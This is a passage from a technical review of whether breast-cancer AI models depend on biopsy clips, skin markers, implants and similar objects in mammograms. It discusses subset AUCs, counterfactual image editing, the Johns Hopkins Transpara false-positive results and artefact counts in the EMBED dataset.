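The overall AUC is 0.82 in the invented training set from the previous section, where 30% of cancers and 5% of non-cancers had a clip. It is just under 0.80 with the proportions from Johns Hopkins, 10.9% and 11.5%. Relying on clips would therefore make the model look slightly better on data like its training set and leave its AUC almost unchanged in screening, even though it would more than double the false positive rate for about a tenth of women.

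The subset test has two weaknesses. First, cancers with clips may be easier to recognise, for example because they are large. That would raise the aligned AUC without lowering the conflicting one, so studies should report both AUCs and not just the gap between them. Second, a scar could raise scores in every woman with a clip. This problem is more difficult because the scar would change both AUCs exactly as the clip would.

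The sample may also be too small. With the 20 cancers in the Johns Hopkins clip group, and under the example's assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the aligned AUC would extend about 0.07 to either side, nearly as much as the 0.08 that the clip adds.

### Reading the clip from internal features

To test for encoding, Tsue and colleagues ran each image through the trained cancer model and kept the 1,280 features it produced. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict an attribute such as the scanner from those features, and measured its AUC on separate images. They also trained a full network to predict the attribute directly from the image. The full network shows whether the information is in the pixels, and the regression shows whether the cancer model has preserved it. They did not include clips among the attributes.

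Being able to read an attribute from a cancer model's features does not show that the model uses it. Before conversion to a probability, the model's score is w·h + c, where h is the list of features, w the weights of the final layer and c a constant. If a clip changes the features by v, it changes the score by w·v. A logistic regression on the features can detect v in almost any direction, but the score changes only if w·v is not zero. The regression might also detect a scar that accompanies the clip. Running it on the features of a network that has never seen a cancer label would help, because general-purpose features may already reveal a crisp white object.

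The closest published evidence on encoding comes from *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026), a study of Mirai, a network that estimates future breast cancer risk from mammograms. The study used Mirai's encoder, the part of the network that computes the features, to sort small image patches into clusters. Biopsy clips or skin markers dominated some of the clusters with the highest positive weights. The paper suggests that they may stand in for a clinical history associated with higher risk. The encoder evidently computes similar features for patches with clips, and the weights may indicate a link with risk. A visual review of clusters can't establish how much Mirai's score for a given woman would fall without her clip.

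Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, describe a way to attach words to individual neurons, the units that make up a network. The "CLIP" in the name stands for contrastive language-image pre-training and has nothing to do with biopsy clips. Mammo-CLIP is a model trained on mammograms paired with radiology reports, so it can measure how well a phrase fits an image. The method has three steps:

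1. Mammo-CLIP scores every image in a test collection against each of 763 words and phrases, 369 of them related to mammography.
2. The researchers record how strongly each neuron in the network under study responds to each image.
3. Each neuron receives the phrase whose scores best match its pattern of responses.

In a test on 84 images, half of which showed breast implants, four of the five phrases that best matched one neuron mentioned implants, and four of the five images that activated it most showed one. All five phrases for another neuron contained the word "calcification". The same method might find a neuron that responds selectively to clips, using a set of images half of which contain clips.

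The phrases may not describe what a neuron responds to. One match for the implant neuron was "peri-implant fluid", which a mammogram cannot show, and one for the calcification neuron was "stable calcification", which nobody can judge from a single exam. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that such phrases match because of a keyword they contain. A neuron labelled "biopsy clip" might respond to anything described with the word "biopsy" or "clip". Even a correct label would be evidence only that the model encodes the clip.

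### Training on the clip alone

Another test is to remove everything but the suspected artefact and train a new model on what is left. Tsue and colleagues did this with view markers, and a model trained on images with no breast tissue still predicted cancer better than chance. For clips, a developer would keep the clip's pixels, blank out the rest and train on the original labels.

The result describes the dataset, not the original cancer model, which may have ignored the clip and used the tissue. It is still more informative than a count. In the invented training set, the clip's presence alone gives an AUC of 0.625. If a clip-only model scored well above that on new images from the same source, it would have to be using something else, such as the clip's shape, its position or the number of clips. If the clips stay in their original positions, part of the gain may come from where in the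 breast cancers tend to occur.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the score, according to some method of calculation. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies a related kind of map to three networks trained with mammograms from a public Vietnamese dataset. For some images, the maps showed influence from regions outside the breast, such as fat on the chest wall. Comparing the map with an outline of the breast is enough to identify this problem.

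Clips are harder because they sit inside the breast, often beside the tissue that prompted the biopsy. One common type of map uses the last layer that still preserves position. In a network like that of Tsue and colleagues, each cell of that layer corresponds to a square about 4.5 mm wide on the original detector. The average displacement in the Innsbruck series was 4.2 mm, so clip and lesion would often fall in the same cell or neighbouring ones.

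Salahuddin and colleagues add that saliency maps often highlight irrelevant areas and miss small calcifications. A bright spot on the map over a clip is a good reason to run an editing experiment. The map alone doesn't show whether the model has learned a link with clips or is responding to the clip's resemblance to calcification, or how much the score would change if the clip were removed.

### Removing or inserting a clip in the same image

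The direct test of reliance compares a model's cancer scores for two versions of one image that differ only in whether the clip is present. Eight literature searches on clips and mammography AI, three of them aimed at this kind of experiment, found no published study that removed or inserted a biopsy clip and measured the effect on a cancer score, but the searches were not exhaustive.

Tools exist for removing features from medical images and for inserting them. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) trains an image generator only on mammograms in BI-RADS category 1 and uses it to fill marked lesions with healthy-looking tissue. The same method could fill the outline of a clip, but the training set would first have to exclude images with old clips, because the generator might otherwise paint a clip back in. *MAM-E* (2023) places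 synthetic lesions anywhere in a mammogram and tests a lesion classifier on the result. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) includes tests that remove pacemakers and chest drains from chest X-rays, and rulers from photographs of skin.

An edit can change a score for reasons unrelated to the clip, such as a seam around the filled patch. The experiment therefore needs controls:

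- Erase the clip. As a control, erase a patch of the same size and shape elsewhere in the same breast, over tissue of similar brightness and away from any lesion.
- Insert a clip into an image without one. As a control, insert a bright object of the same size, contrast and edge sharpness that is not a clip, at the same place.

*Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020) gives a precedent in mammography for the control patch. It scores a classifier on 334 test images with masses and 778 without, first unedited, then with random patches of healthy tissue filled in, then with the masses filled in. Only filling in the masses should change the score much.

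The clip's effect is the drop in score from erasing it minus the drop from erasing the control patch, averaged over many images. If the effect is close to zero, the model probably does not rely on the clip. If it is clearly positive, the clip or the tissue directly around it raised the score. Inserting a clip can help separate the two because it leaves the surrounding tissue in place.

If an inserted clip raises the score much more than the other bright object does, the model is responding to something specific to clips. Similar rises suggest a general response to small bright objects, as in the calcification case. However, the model may still have learned to associate clips with cancer while recognising them only as small, white and sharp-edged. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing models trained with and without clips.

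Researchers should measure the change before the final conversion to a probability, since a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise. They also need to edit both views of a breast consistently. Tsue and colleagues average the views of each breast and take the higher breast score as the exam score. In such a system, editing one of two views moves the breast score by only half as much as it moves that view's score, and leaves the exam score unchanged if the other breast scores higher before and after the edit.

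Generated edits can change more than intended. In *RadEdit* (2023), when an existing method removed a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray, it also removed the chest drain. In *PRISM* (2025), removing an enlarged heart also removed the pacemaker. Similarly, an edit meant to remove a clip might also remove calcifications beside it. To address this, *RadEdit* uses outlines that fix which pixels may change. If software draws those outlines for clips, it will sometimes outline a calcification instead, given error rates like those of Schnitzler and colleagues, so a radiologist should check the outlines.

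No digital edit reproduces every effect of a real clip. Erasing the clip's pixels leaves any effect the clip had on exposure and image processing. A network may also reach the same score using other features. Hall (2023), in *Deep Learning Detection of Mammography Abnormalities*, reports a conference study in which AI detected cancer with an average AUC of 0.87 after the visible abnormality had been removed from the images. The networks may have found signs elsewhere in the breast, or traces of the removal. Similarly, a score that stays high after someone erases a clip may rest on the biopsy scar, which would have had the same misleading association in training.

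Planting a shortcut can show whether the test works. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), researchers trained ten models, each with a different level of artificial association between the view of a chest X-ray and fluid around the lungs. They then edited the view in test images. The share of fluid predictions that changed rose from 11% with no planted association to 47% with the strongest. AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten models, so the shortcut would have been hard to detect from ordinary accuracy figures. A clip experiment needs its control edits because some predictions change even without a planted shortcut, as the 11% shows.

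For mammography, a developer could start with a training set that has no clips, insert clips into a different share of the cancer images for each of several models, and run the removal test on every model. If the measured effect rises with the share, the test can detect a learned link between clips and cancer. The developer could then use these results as a scale for interpreting an existing model's result.

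## How a commercial tool scores women with clips

The Johns Hopkins study by Ambinder and colleagues tested Transpara, a detection tool sold by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Among women without cancer, Transpara put 6.2% of those with a clip in its highest risk category, compared with 2.7% of those with neither a clip nor past breast surgery. The gap is too large to be chance, but the clip may not be its cause. Women with clips may also have scars, and some still have the benign lump or calcifications that led to the biopsy.

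### The exams, the scores and the groups

Johns Hopkins began using Transpara in March 2024. The study started with 27,298 screening exams from between August 2024 and February 2025 and excluded 2,871 because of missing data. Ten specialist breast radiologists read the remaining 24,427 exams, one per woman, with access to the output of Transpara version 1.7.4-A, which they were free to ignore. None had used an AI tool for mammography before the hospital introduced Transpara.

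Transpara scores an exam from 1 to 98. ScreenPoint classes scores of 1 to 42 as low risk, 43 to 74 as intermediate, and 75 to 98 as elevated. On each view, the tool also marks up to two findings that it rates as intermediate or elevated.

The researchers used keywords in the mammogram reports to sort women into three groups: those with a clip and no recorded surgery, those with past surgery, and a reference group with neither. Surgery included tissue removal, implants, breast reductions and breast lifts. An exam counted as cancer if pathology confirmed invasive cancer or ductal carcinoma in situ, and as cancer-free if no such diagnosis followed within a year.

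### False positives and detected cancers

The table gives the main results, with counts and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Reference | Clip, no surgery | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, elevated | 2.7% (514 of 19,123; 2.5–2.9%) | 6.2% (154 of 2,473; 5.3–7.2%) | 5.9% (156 of 2,626; 5.1–6.9%) |
| False positive rate, intermediate or elevated | 35.6% (6,812 of 19,123; 34.9–36.3%) | 47.9% (1,184 of 2,473; 45.9–49.8%) | 47.9% (1,259 of 2,626; 46.0–49.9%) |
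| Positive predictive value, elevated | 13.6% (81 of 595; 11.1–16.6%) | 4.9% (8 of 162; 2.5–9.4%) | 5.5% (9 of 165; 2.9–10.0%) |
| Sensitivity, elevated | 49.4% (81 of 164; 41.8–57.0%) | 40.0% (8 of 20; 21.9–61.3%) | 42.9% (9 of 21; 24.5–63.5%) |
| Sensitivity, intermediate or elevated | 92.1% (151 of 164; 86.9–95.3%) | 90.0% (18 of 20; 69.9–97.2%) | 90.5% (19 of 21; 71.1–97.3%) |
| Cancers with a mark on the cancer itself | 86.6% (142 of 164; 80.5–91.0%) | 80.0% (16 of 20; 58.4–91.9%) | 81.0% (17 of 21; 60.0–92.3%) |

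At the reference group's rate, about 66 of the 2,473 cancer-free women with clips would have had an elevated score, but 154 did. The relative difference was smaller at the lower threshold, where over a third of cancer-free women in the reference group already scored as intermediate or elevated.

Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, so the lower positive predictive value comes from the tool's scores. The likelihood ratio of an elevated score (sensitivity divided by the false positive rate) is about 18 in the reference group and 6 in the clip group, so an elevated score is about a third as likely to mean cancer in a woman with a clip. The paper's closing paragraph gives the figure as roughly half, but the paper's own counts give a third. ScreenPoint tells users to expect 167 cancers per 1,000 elevated exams. The reference group had 136 and the clip group 49, so a radiologist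 who relied on the company's figure would overestimate the risk for a woman with a clip more than threefold.

None of the differences in sensitivity is statistically significant. With only 20 cancers in the clip group, the study could have missed a large difference in either direction.

Ambinder and colleagues warn that if radiologists treat the score as a reason to recall, they could recall more women without finding more cancers. They do not report recall rates for the three groups, so the study does not show whether women with clips had more unnecessary follow-up.

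### What the tool marked

The paper illustrates three false positives. In the first, Transpara marked a gel-based clip in both views, scoring it 70 in each, and ultrasound confirmed that the object was a clip. In the second, it marked a metal clip in the craniocaudal view, with a score of 72. In the third, it marked the site of an old lumpectomy (an operation that removes a tumour with some surrounding tissue), with scores of 53 and 49. In a separate example, a woman had both a clip and an invasive cancer. Transpara marked the cancer, with scores of 66 and 65, but not the clip.

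The tool evidently marks some clips and not others. The scores of 70 and 72 are in the intermediate range, so these two clips alone would not explain an elevated exam. The researchers did not report how many of the 154 elevated false positives had a mark on a clip, which would be the most useful single figure. If most of the marks were on clips, the likely cause would be either the clip or the tissue next to it, whereas marks elsewhere in the breast would suggest another cause.

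Transpara marks soft-tissue findings with circles and calcifications with diamonds, so the shape of the mark might have shown whether it mistook the metal clip for a calcification. The caption describes a yellow circle. However, another caption describes a yellow circle around calcifications that proved to be cancer, so the circles may be annotations added for readers rather than Transpara's own marks.

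### A limit of two marks per view

Transpara marks at most two findings per view, so Ambinder and colleagues suggest that benign changes could take both marks and leave a cancer unmarked. Suppose a view contains a clip that scores 70, a patch of scarred fat that scores 66 and a cancer that scores 60. The tool would mark the clip and the fat but not the cancer. The exam would still count as a detected cancer at the intermediate threshold, even though neither mark on that view would show the radiologist where the cancer is.

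A single clip can't use up both available marks, and the cancer may also be marked in the other view. In the clip group, 18 cancers were in exams scored intermediate or elevated, and the tool marked 16 of them. In the reference group, it marked 142 of 151. The miss rates were 11% and 6%, but the 11% comes from only two women, and the paper does not report whether clips took the available marks in either case.

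### Age and breast density

The clip group was slightly older than the reference group and more often had dense breasts. Density affects false positives. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, an AI algorithm recalled 4.0% of women with non-dense breasts and 6.5% of those with heterogeneously dense breasts, the second-densest of four categories.

The difference in density at Johns Hopkins is too small to explain the result. If dense breasts there had the same relative increase, the clip group's expected false positive rate would be about 2.8% instead of 2.7%. Extremely dense breasts make up 6.9% of the reference group and 9.5% of the clip group, so even if every false positive came from this category, density would raise the clip group's rate only to 3.7%.

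Age is also a weak explanation. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* found that thresholds chosen for women aged 40 to 49 raised the false positive rates of three AI systems by 130% to 232% in a population with the full range of ages. Scores can therefore differ a lot between women decades apart in age. But if ages at Johns Hopkins were roughly normally distributed, about 22% of the reference group and 14% of the clip group were under 50. Even if women under 50 never had a false positive, this age difference would make the clip group's rate only about a tenth higher than the reference group's.

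Ambinder and colleagues also compare women with and without false positives within the clip group. Those with false positives were older, less often White and less often had dense breasts. This comparison includes 192 false positives and 2,586 women, although the main results have 154 false positives and the group has only 2,493 women. The surgery group's total is also too high. These discrepancies need a correction or an explanation before anyone relies on the associations.

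### The tissue that led to the biopsy

Software may still flag a benign lesion that a radiologist once found suspicious. A core needle biopsy can leave most of the lesion in place, so a woman may return to screening with both the lesion and a clip.

Transpara gives many benign lesions high scores even before a biopsy leaves a clip in them. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* tested it on screening exams that led to an X-ray-guided biopsy. Specificity was only about 25%, so roughly three quarters of the exams without cancer scored above the threshold. These exams are unusually difficult because radiologists had already judged them worth a biopsy. Many women in the Johns Hopkins clip group would have belonged to a similar group before their biopsies.

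*Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector* (Zouzos, Milovanovic and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern with a different product, Lunit's Insight MMG, in screening exams from Stockholm. The software flagged 3.6% of healthy women with no benign biopsy on record (265 of 7,371) and 8.5% of those who had already had one (5 of 59). It also flagged 15% of women whose benign biopsy came after the exam (20 of 135), and a clip from that later biopsy cannot explain this result.

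The rise from 3.6% to 8.5% is close in relative terms to the one at Johns Hopkins, but the 8.5% is based on only five of 59 women, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 18%. The study does not report which women had clips. Two radiologists who read the same exams flagged 5 and 4 of the 59 women, although they normally had access to the biopsy history. Zouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that changes left by the biopsy did not specifically mislead the software. With so few women, the results support little more than the conclusion that the software and the radiologists flagged women at similar rates.

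The biopsy also leaves a scar, which can distort the surrounding tissue and resemble cancer. In the Swedish data, the software flagged 3 of 9 women who had a biopsy in the six months before the exam, 2 of 39 who had one six to 24 months before, and none of 16 who had one earlier. These differences were not statistically significant. A real decline would suggest that healing tissue explained the flags, because a metal clip looks much the same after two years.

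The false positive rate in the Johns Hopkins surgery group was almost the same as in the clip group, which somewhat supports scarring as a cause. But the surgery group includes women with biopsy clips and women with implants, so it is not a clip-free comparison.

Radiologists had more false positives after benign biopsies long before this software existed. Taplin, Abraham and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Previous Benign Breast Biopsy on the Interpretive Performance*, found that specificity at later screening was 2.3 percentage points lower in women with a previous benign biopsy, and it remained significantly lower after adjustment for the women's characteristics. They do not claim that the biopsy itself caused the difference. At Johns Hopkins, Transpara's specificity at the elevated threshold was 3.5 points lower in the clip group than in the reference group. The two figures come from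 different readers and thresholds, but together they suggest that some of the difficulty of reading these women's mammograms comes from the breasts themselves.

### How the clip itself could raise the score

Transpara marked two clips, which makes it plausible that clips cause at least some of the excess. A gel-based clip can look like a small mass, and a metal one like a calcification. Transpara may also have learned a link between clips and cancer from its training images.

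Outsiders cannot check the training images for that link because the details are proprietary. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study that used a closely related version, reports that Transpara 1.7 was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers and cancers that radiologists had previously missed. "Biopsy-proven" means that a biopsy confirmed the cancer, but the mammogram could have been taken before or after that biopsy, so readers cannot tell from the term whether the cancer images include new clips.

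A radiologist can dismiss an old clip or scar partly because it looked the same on the previous mammogram. Version 1.7.4-A probably could not make that comparison. When the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared version 2.1.0, the clearance summary listed comparison with earlier exams as a new function relative to version 1.7.2 (FDA, 2024). Without that function, the software has one less way to correct a false alarm, but this does not explain why the clip or tissue looks suspicious in the first place.

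### Whether clips raise every score

One simple explanation is that a clip adds the same amount to every score, as in the earlier example. If so, sensitivity should rise along with the false positive rate, and the cancers in the clip group provide a way to test this.

The size of the expected rise follows from the false positive rates, if scores are normally distributed. The shift m that would produce the observed rates, in standard deviations of the cancer-free scores, is

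elevated threshold: m = Φ⁻¹(0.062) − Φ⁻¹(0.027) ≈ 0.39

intermediate threshold: m = Φ⁻¹(0.479) − Φ⁻¹(0.356) ≈ 0.32.

These values are similar, so an equal rise in all scores fits the cancer-free exams fairly well. Judging from the reference group's two sensitivities, scores for cancers are spread about 1.1 times as widely as scores for cancer-free exams. A shift of 0.39 should then raise sensitivity at the elevated threshold from 49% to about 63%, or 13 of the 20 cancers, but Transpara scored only 8 as elevated.

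A clip could also produce false positives without raising every score. In Lunit's product, the most suspicious of the four images determines the exam's score. If Transpara works in a similar way, a clip matters only when it looks more suspicious than everything else. Let r be the share of exams in which a clip, or a scar beside it, is enough to make the score elevated. To match the observed false positive rate,

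0.062 = 1 − (1 − 0.027)(1 − r),

which gives an r of about 3.6%. If r is the same in women with cancer, sensitivity would be

1 − (1 − 0.494)(1 − 0.036) ≈ 51%,

or about 10 of 20.

The observed 8 is closer to this second prediction. A result of 8 or fewer would occur about 3% of the time under the first prediction and about 22% under the second. That would be evidence against an equal rise if the cancers in the two groups were otherwise alike, but a larger share of those in the clip group were interval cancers, which are found after a negative screening exam (5 of 20, compared with 10 of 164 in the reference group). Across the whole study, women or their doctors found most interval cancers as lumps or on MRI, and Transpara gave only 1 of 18 an elevated score.

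Among cancers that radiologists detected at screening, the tool placed 8 of 15 in the clip group and 81 of 154 in the reference group in the elevated category, or 53% of each. With an equal rise, about 10 of the 15 would be expected in that category, and chance alone would give 8 or fewer about one time in five. The study has too few cancers to decide between the two explanations, and neither calculation distinguishes the effect of a clip from that of a scar.

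### Limits of the Johns Hopkins study

The results come from one version of one product at one institution. The group comparisons do not adjust for age, density or any other difference. The researchers did not extract the number of clips or any history of radiotherapy, and they did not examine which image features produced the high scores.

Relying on report keywords could bias the result in either direction. If radiologists left clips out of their reports at random, the difference would look smaller. But the omissions may not be random, because the radiologists could see Transpara's output when they wrote their reports. A radiologist might mention a clip only to explain why she is dismissing Transpara's mark on it, which would concentrate false positives in the clip group.

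This second bias would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. If clips had no effect, both groups would have the same overall false positive rate of about 3.1%. For the clip group to contain 154 elevated false positives, radiologists would have had to mention the clip in every such exam and leave it out of about half the others. A weaker bias could still explain part of the difference. Using biopsy records to define the groups would avoid this bias.

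Showing radiologists the software's output also affects measured sensitivity. A mark on a cancer may prompt the radiologist to find it, while a cancer that both miss is counted only if someone diagnoses it within the follow-up period. This would make sensitivity look higher in every group. Running the software on past exams that radiologists had read without it would better measure the tool on its own.

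### Other products and older software

Searches found no comparable study of another commercial tool that reports results separately for women with clips. Ordinary accuracy studies seldom report enough detail to reveal the problem. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies with 447,676 exams, found that only one reported where the false marks were. A false positive rate for all women does not show whether the software responded to a clip, a scar or normal tissue.

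Older computer-aided detection software also placed many marks on images without cancer. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* compared an older program, ImageChecker, with a newer AI prototype on 245 screening exams, and recorded each mark's location and whether it was for a mass or a calcification. Those categories do not show how often either program marked clips. Comparing old and new programs on exams with clips would help separate the explanations, especially if the older program used hand-written rules for bright spots and could not have learned a link between clips and cancer from labelled images.

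ScreenPoint's FDA summary for Transpara 1.7.2 describes a test on 10,690 exams but gives no results for women with clips (copy hosted by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, 2022). The summary for version 2.1.0 reports subgroups by ethnicity, age, density, lesion type and other characteristics, but not by clips or past surgery. It sets the elevated threshold at 97% specificity, or a false positive rate of 3%. The rate in the Johns Hopkins reference group is close to 3%, and the rate in the clip group is about twice that, although the hospital used an earlier version.

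US rules for this type of software (also reproduced on the Innolitics page) require the labelling to warn of situations where a device may not perform as expected, including "for certain subpopulations". They also call for a summary of test results by relevant confounders, such as medical history. Women with clips could fit both provisions. The public summaries are not the full labelling, so they do not show whether ScreenPoint already warns users about clips.

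When the hospital introduced the software, ScreenPoint Medical (2024) said it would help radiologists detect cancers earlier and reduce recall rates. A brief search found no response from the company to the Johns Hopkins results, dated October 2026.

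## Skin markers, implants and other visible objects

Objects other than biopsy clips could also influence a model's score on a mammogram. Radiographers stick markers on the skin, some women have implants or pacemakers, and many images have the side and view written in a corner. Researchers have published counts by label from a large public collection for most of these objects, but not for clips.

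### Five kinds of object in EMBED

In *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz searched the 398,458 public images in EMBED, the Emory University collection, for five kinds of object:

- circular skin markers, which show the position of a mole
- triangular skin markers, which show where someone felt a lump
- breast implants
- support devices, such as pacemakers and metallic sensors
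- the hardware for spot compression and magnification, which radiologists use to look more closely at a small area

An image with a biopsy clip and none of these objects therefore counted as free of artefacts.

The researchers labelled 22,012 images by hand. They began with a random sample, then used an early version of their detector to find more images that contained an object or could easily be mistaken for one that did. These objects are therefore more common in the hand-labelled set than in the full EMBED collection. Circles, for example, appear in 22% of the labelled images and about 10% of the full collection. The labelled set also has 1,186 images with triangles, 1,815 with implants, 286 with support devices and 1,250 with spot compression. On a held-out part of this set, the final detector had an average AUC of 0.993, and its balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity)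 was above 98% for every object.

The researchers then ran the detector on the whole collection, and it found at least one object in 22% of the images. The rows below overlap because an image can show more than one object.

| | Normal images | Non-negative images | Share non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 251,805 | 57,699 | 18.6% |
| Circle | 31,698 | 7,148 | 18.4% |
| Triangle | 3,769 | 7,477 | 66.5% |
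| Implant | 8,973 | 2,111 | 19.0% |
| Support device | 775 | 309 | 28.5% |
| Spot compression | 6,734 | 27,370 | 80.3% |
| All images | 301,416 | 97,042 | 24.4% |

Even a small error rate can distort the counts for the rarer objects. If the detector wrongly reported a triangle in 1% of the normal images, those errors would account for about 3,000 of the 3,769 normal images counted as having triangles. The true association between triangles and the label would then be stronger than the table shows.

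### A label that includes benign findings

Schueppert and colleagues counted an image as normal if its BI-RADS category was 1, and as "non-negative" if the category was above 1 or pathology had confirmed cancer. Non-negative images therefore include benign findings (category 2) as well as cancers. Schueppert and colleagues do not state how they treated category 0.

This rule could make even an old clip predictive of a positive label. A radiologist who mentions a stable clip in the report might choose category 2 rather than 1, which would give the image a positive label even though nobody suspects cancer. The same could happen with implants, but images with implants have positive labels barely more often than images with none of the five objects.

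### Objects that record a suspicion

A triangular skin marker or a spot-compression view is evidence that someone was already concerned about that breast. According to the Radiological Society of North America, both are common in EMBED because it contains diagnostic as well as screening exams.

Spot compression has the stronger association with the label. It appears in 28.2% of the non-negative images and 2.2% of the normal ones, a likelihood ratio of about 13. A model that detected only spot compression would have an AUC of 0.63 on the full collection. Schueppert and colleagues write that nearly all spot-compression images are non-negative, but their counts give 80%. In many of the other 20%, the closer view probably ruled out a suspected abnormality.

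Developers who want to exclude spot-compression images cannot rely on EMBED's tag for them. Schueppert and colleagues found that the tag misses many of these images, and their detector identified 756 more than the tag did.

The likelihood ratio for a triangle is about 6, but spot compression may account for part of this, since a radiologist may compress the area under the triangle. In the non-negative group, the object counts total about 5,100 more than the number of images with an object, so up to that many images could show both a triangle and spot compression. Even if all of them did, the ratio for triangles among images without spot compression would still be about 2.7.

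Other skin markers indicate things that are usually harmless. An American College of Radiology proposal for software that recognises skin markers lists raised moles, surgical scars and a nipple out of profile. Radiologists want these marked because each can look like a finding. In EMBED, an image with a circle is about as likely to be non-negative as an image with none of the five objects. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), an image-generation study that reuses the detector's output, found almost no correlation (−0.04) between circles and breast density.

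Images with a support device are somewhat more often non-negative. Age may explain this, because pacemakers are most common in older women, who also have more breast cancer.

### How a screening model scored these images

Schueppert and colleagues trained one network to separate non-negative from normal images and another to sort images into the four density categories. They excluded spot-compression images from both, so the study does not show how a model would respond to the object with the strongest association. They also excluded C-view images, which are two-dimensional images computed from tomosynthesis. The counts in the earlier table include both types of excluded image.

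| | Screening model, AUC | Density model, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| None of the objects | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Circle | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Triangle | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Implant | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Support device | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The overall AUC is the same as the AUC for images without the objects, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure would see no problem.

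The researchers set one threshold for the whole test set, where overall sensitivity and specificity were equal. At that threshold, the screening model classified images with triangles as positive so consistently that its specificity for them was extremely low. Specificity also fell substantially for images with implants and support devices.

The result for support devices is the least certain. If a quarter of the device images went into the test set, the set contained at most about 270 of them. The 95% confidence interval for their AUC of 0.83 would then extend at least 0.06 in either direction, which would include the overall AUC of 0.86.

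### Triangles: probably a learned link

The screening model could have learned that triangles predict the positive label, or these images could have been difficult for it for some other reason. Three details of the results favour the first explanation.

Circles are also bright stickers on the skin, but they are barely associated with the label, and the model's AUC on images containing them was normal. Schueppert and colleagues do not list circles among the objects that lowered specificity. The model was therefore probably not reacting to stickers in general.

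The density model also did nearly as well on images with triangles as on the rest. If triangles made images hard for a network to analyse, this model's accuracy should have fallen too.

Specificity depends only on the normal images, which are in BI-RADS category 1. The radiologist reported no finding in them, so a visible lump is unlikely to explain their high scores. Other differences could still contribute. For example, women with a lump may be younger and have denser breasts than women at routine screening.

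A learned link does not fully explain why the AUC within the triangle group fell to 0.79, because adding the same amount to every score would leave that AUC unchanged. Some lumps can be felt and seen on ultrasound but not on a mammogram. If the BI-RADS category took the ultrasound into account, the triangle would be the only visible sign of the lump in some positive images, and the model would have little to separate them from normal images with a triangle.

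A model can reasonably use the triangle in a clinic for women with symptoms, where a lump is a real reason for concern. Women who attend screening have no symptoms, so few of their images should have a triangle. A model that relied on triangles would lose that help in screening, and its results on a test set that mixed the two groups would overstate how well it detects cancers in screening.

### Implants: probably a difficult image

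Implants have almost no association with the label in EMBED, so the screening model could learn little from their presence alone. Yet its AUC fell further on images with implants than on those with any other object, and the density model was also least accurate on them. The simplest explanation is that images with implants are hard for both models.

Ishwar, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Image-Based Breast Implant Detection for Mammography Dataset Curation and Near-Real-Time Deployment*, describe how implants distort the breast and hide part of the tissue. They cite research in which implants reduced the sensitivity of mammography by up to 30%. Implants also require extra images, for which the radiographer pushes the implant back and pulls the breast tissue forward. A woman can therefore have some images that are mostly implant and others that show little or none of it.

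Models may also have difficulty with implants because few training images show them. Only 2.8% of the EMBED images show an implant, and some datasets have none. *MammosighTR Nationwide BI-RADS Labelled Mammograms* describes a Turkish screening collection that excluded implants to avoid biasing the BI-RADS assessment. A model trained only on that collection would have no exposure to implants before clinical use. More training images with implants could reduce this difficulty, but they could not reveal the tissue behind the implant.

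An implant can also be a sign of past cancer, because some women receive one after cancer surgery. The EMBED counts do not separate these from cosmetic implants, so one group could hide an association in the other.

Developers seldom report how well their tools work for women with implants. Ishwar and colleagues write that neither research nor commercial cancer-detection models have separately reported results for this group, and that US regulatory clearances do not state any requirement to report them.

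Identifying women with implants is also difficult. Ishwar and colleagues first labelled 6,000 EMBED images using the image files and clinical records, then checked every image by eye. About 23% of the initial labels were wrong. Across the whole collection, the image files, clinical records and view names all indicated an implant in only 50 exams, while 19,588 exams had an implant tag in the image file alone. Some of the errors may come from images of women with implants in which the implant had been pushed completely out of view.

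Ishwar and colleagues trained networks to find implants in images of only 224 by 224 pixels, with accuracies of 97.6% to 98.9%. The same approach would not work for clips at that resolution, because the smallest would shrink to a pixel or two.

### Where biopsy clips fit in

Like a triangular skin marker or a spot-compression view, a new clip in a cancer awaiting surgery indicates that someone found the area suspicious before the radiographer took the image. A clip left after a benign biopsy is more like an implant, since neither is much evidence of cancer.

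An implant can hide a large part of the breast, but a clip covers only a few millimetres. If a model does worse on images with old clips, hidden tissue is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

Researchers could find out how clips are distributed in EMBED by adding a sixth label to the public annotations of 22,012 hand-checked images, then counting clips among normal and non-negative images. They would need to separate category 2 (benign) from the suspicious categories and proven cancers. Otherwise, a clip that only led to a benign rating would look like a predictor of disease.

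### Erasing skin markers

Schueppert and colleagues did not test how removing markers changes the model's scores, so their evidence for a learned link is indirect. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, have since built an image generator that could help with that experiment. They trained it on the hand-labelled EMBED images, with separate inputs for whether a triangle is present, whether a circle is present, breast density and the cancer label. To erase a triangle, they change the triangle input and keep the other three fixed.

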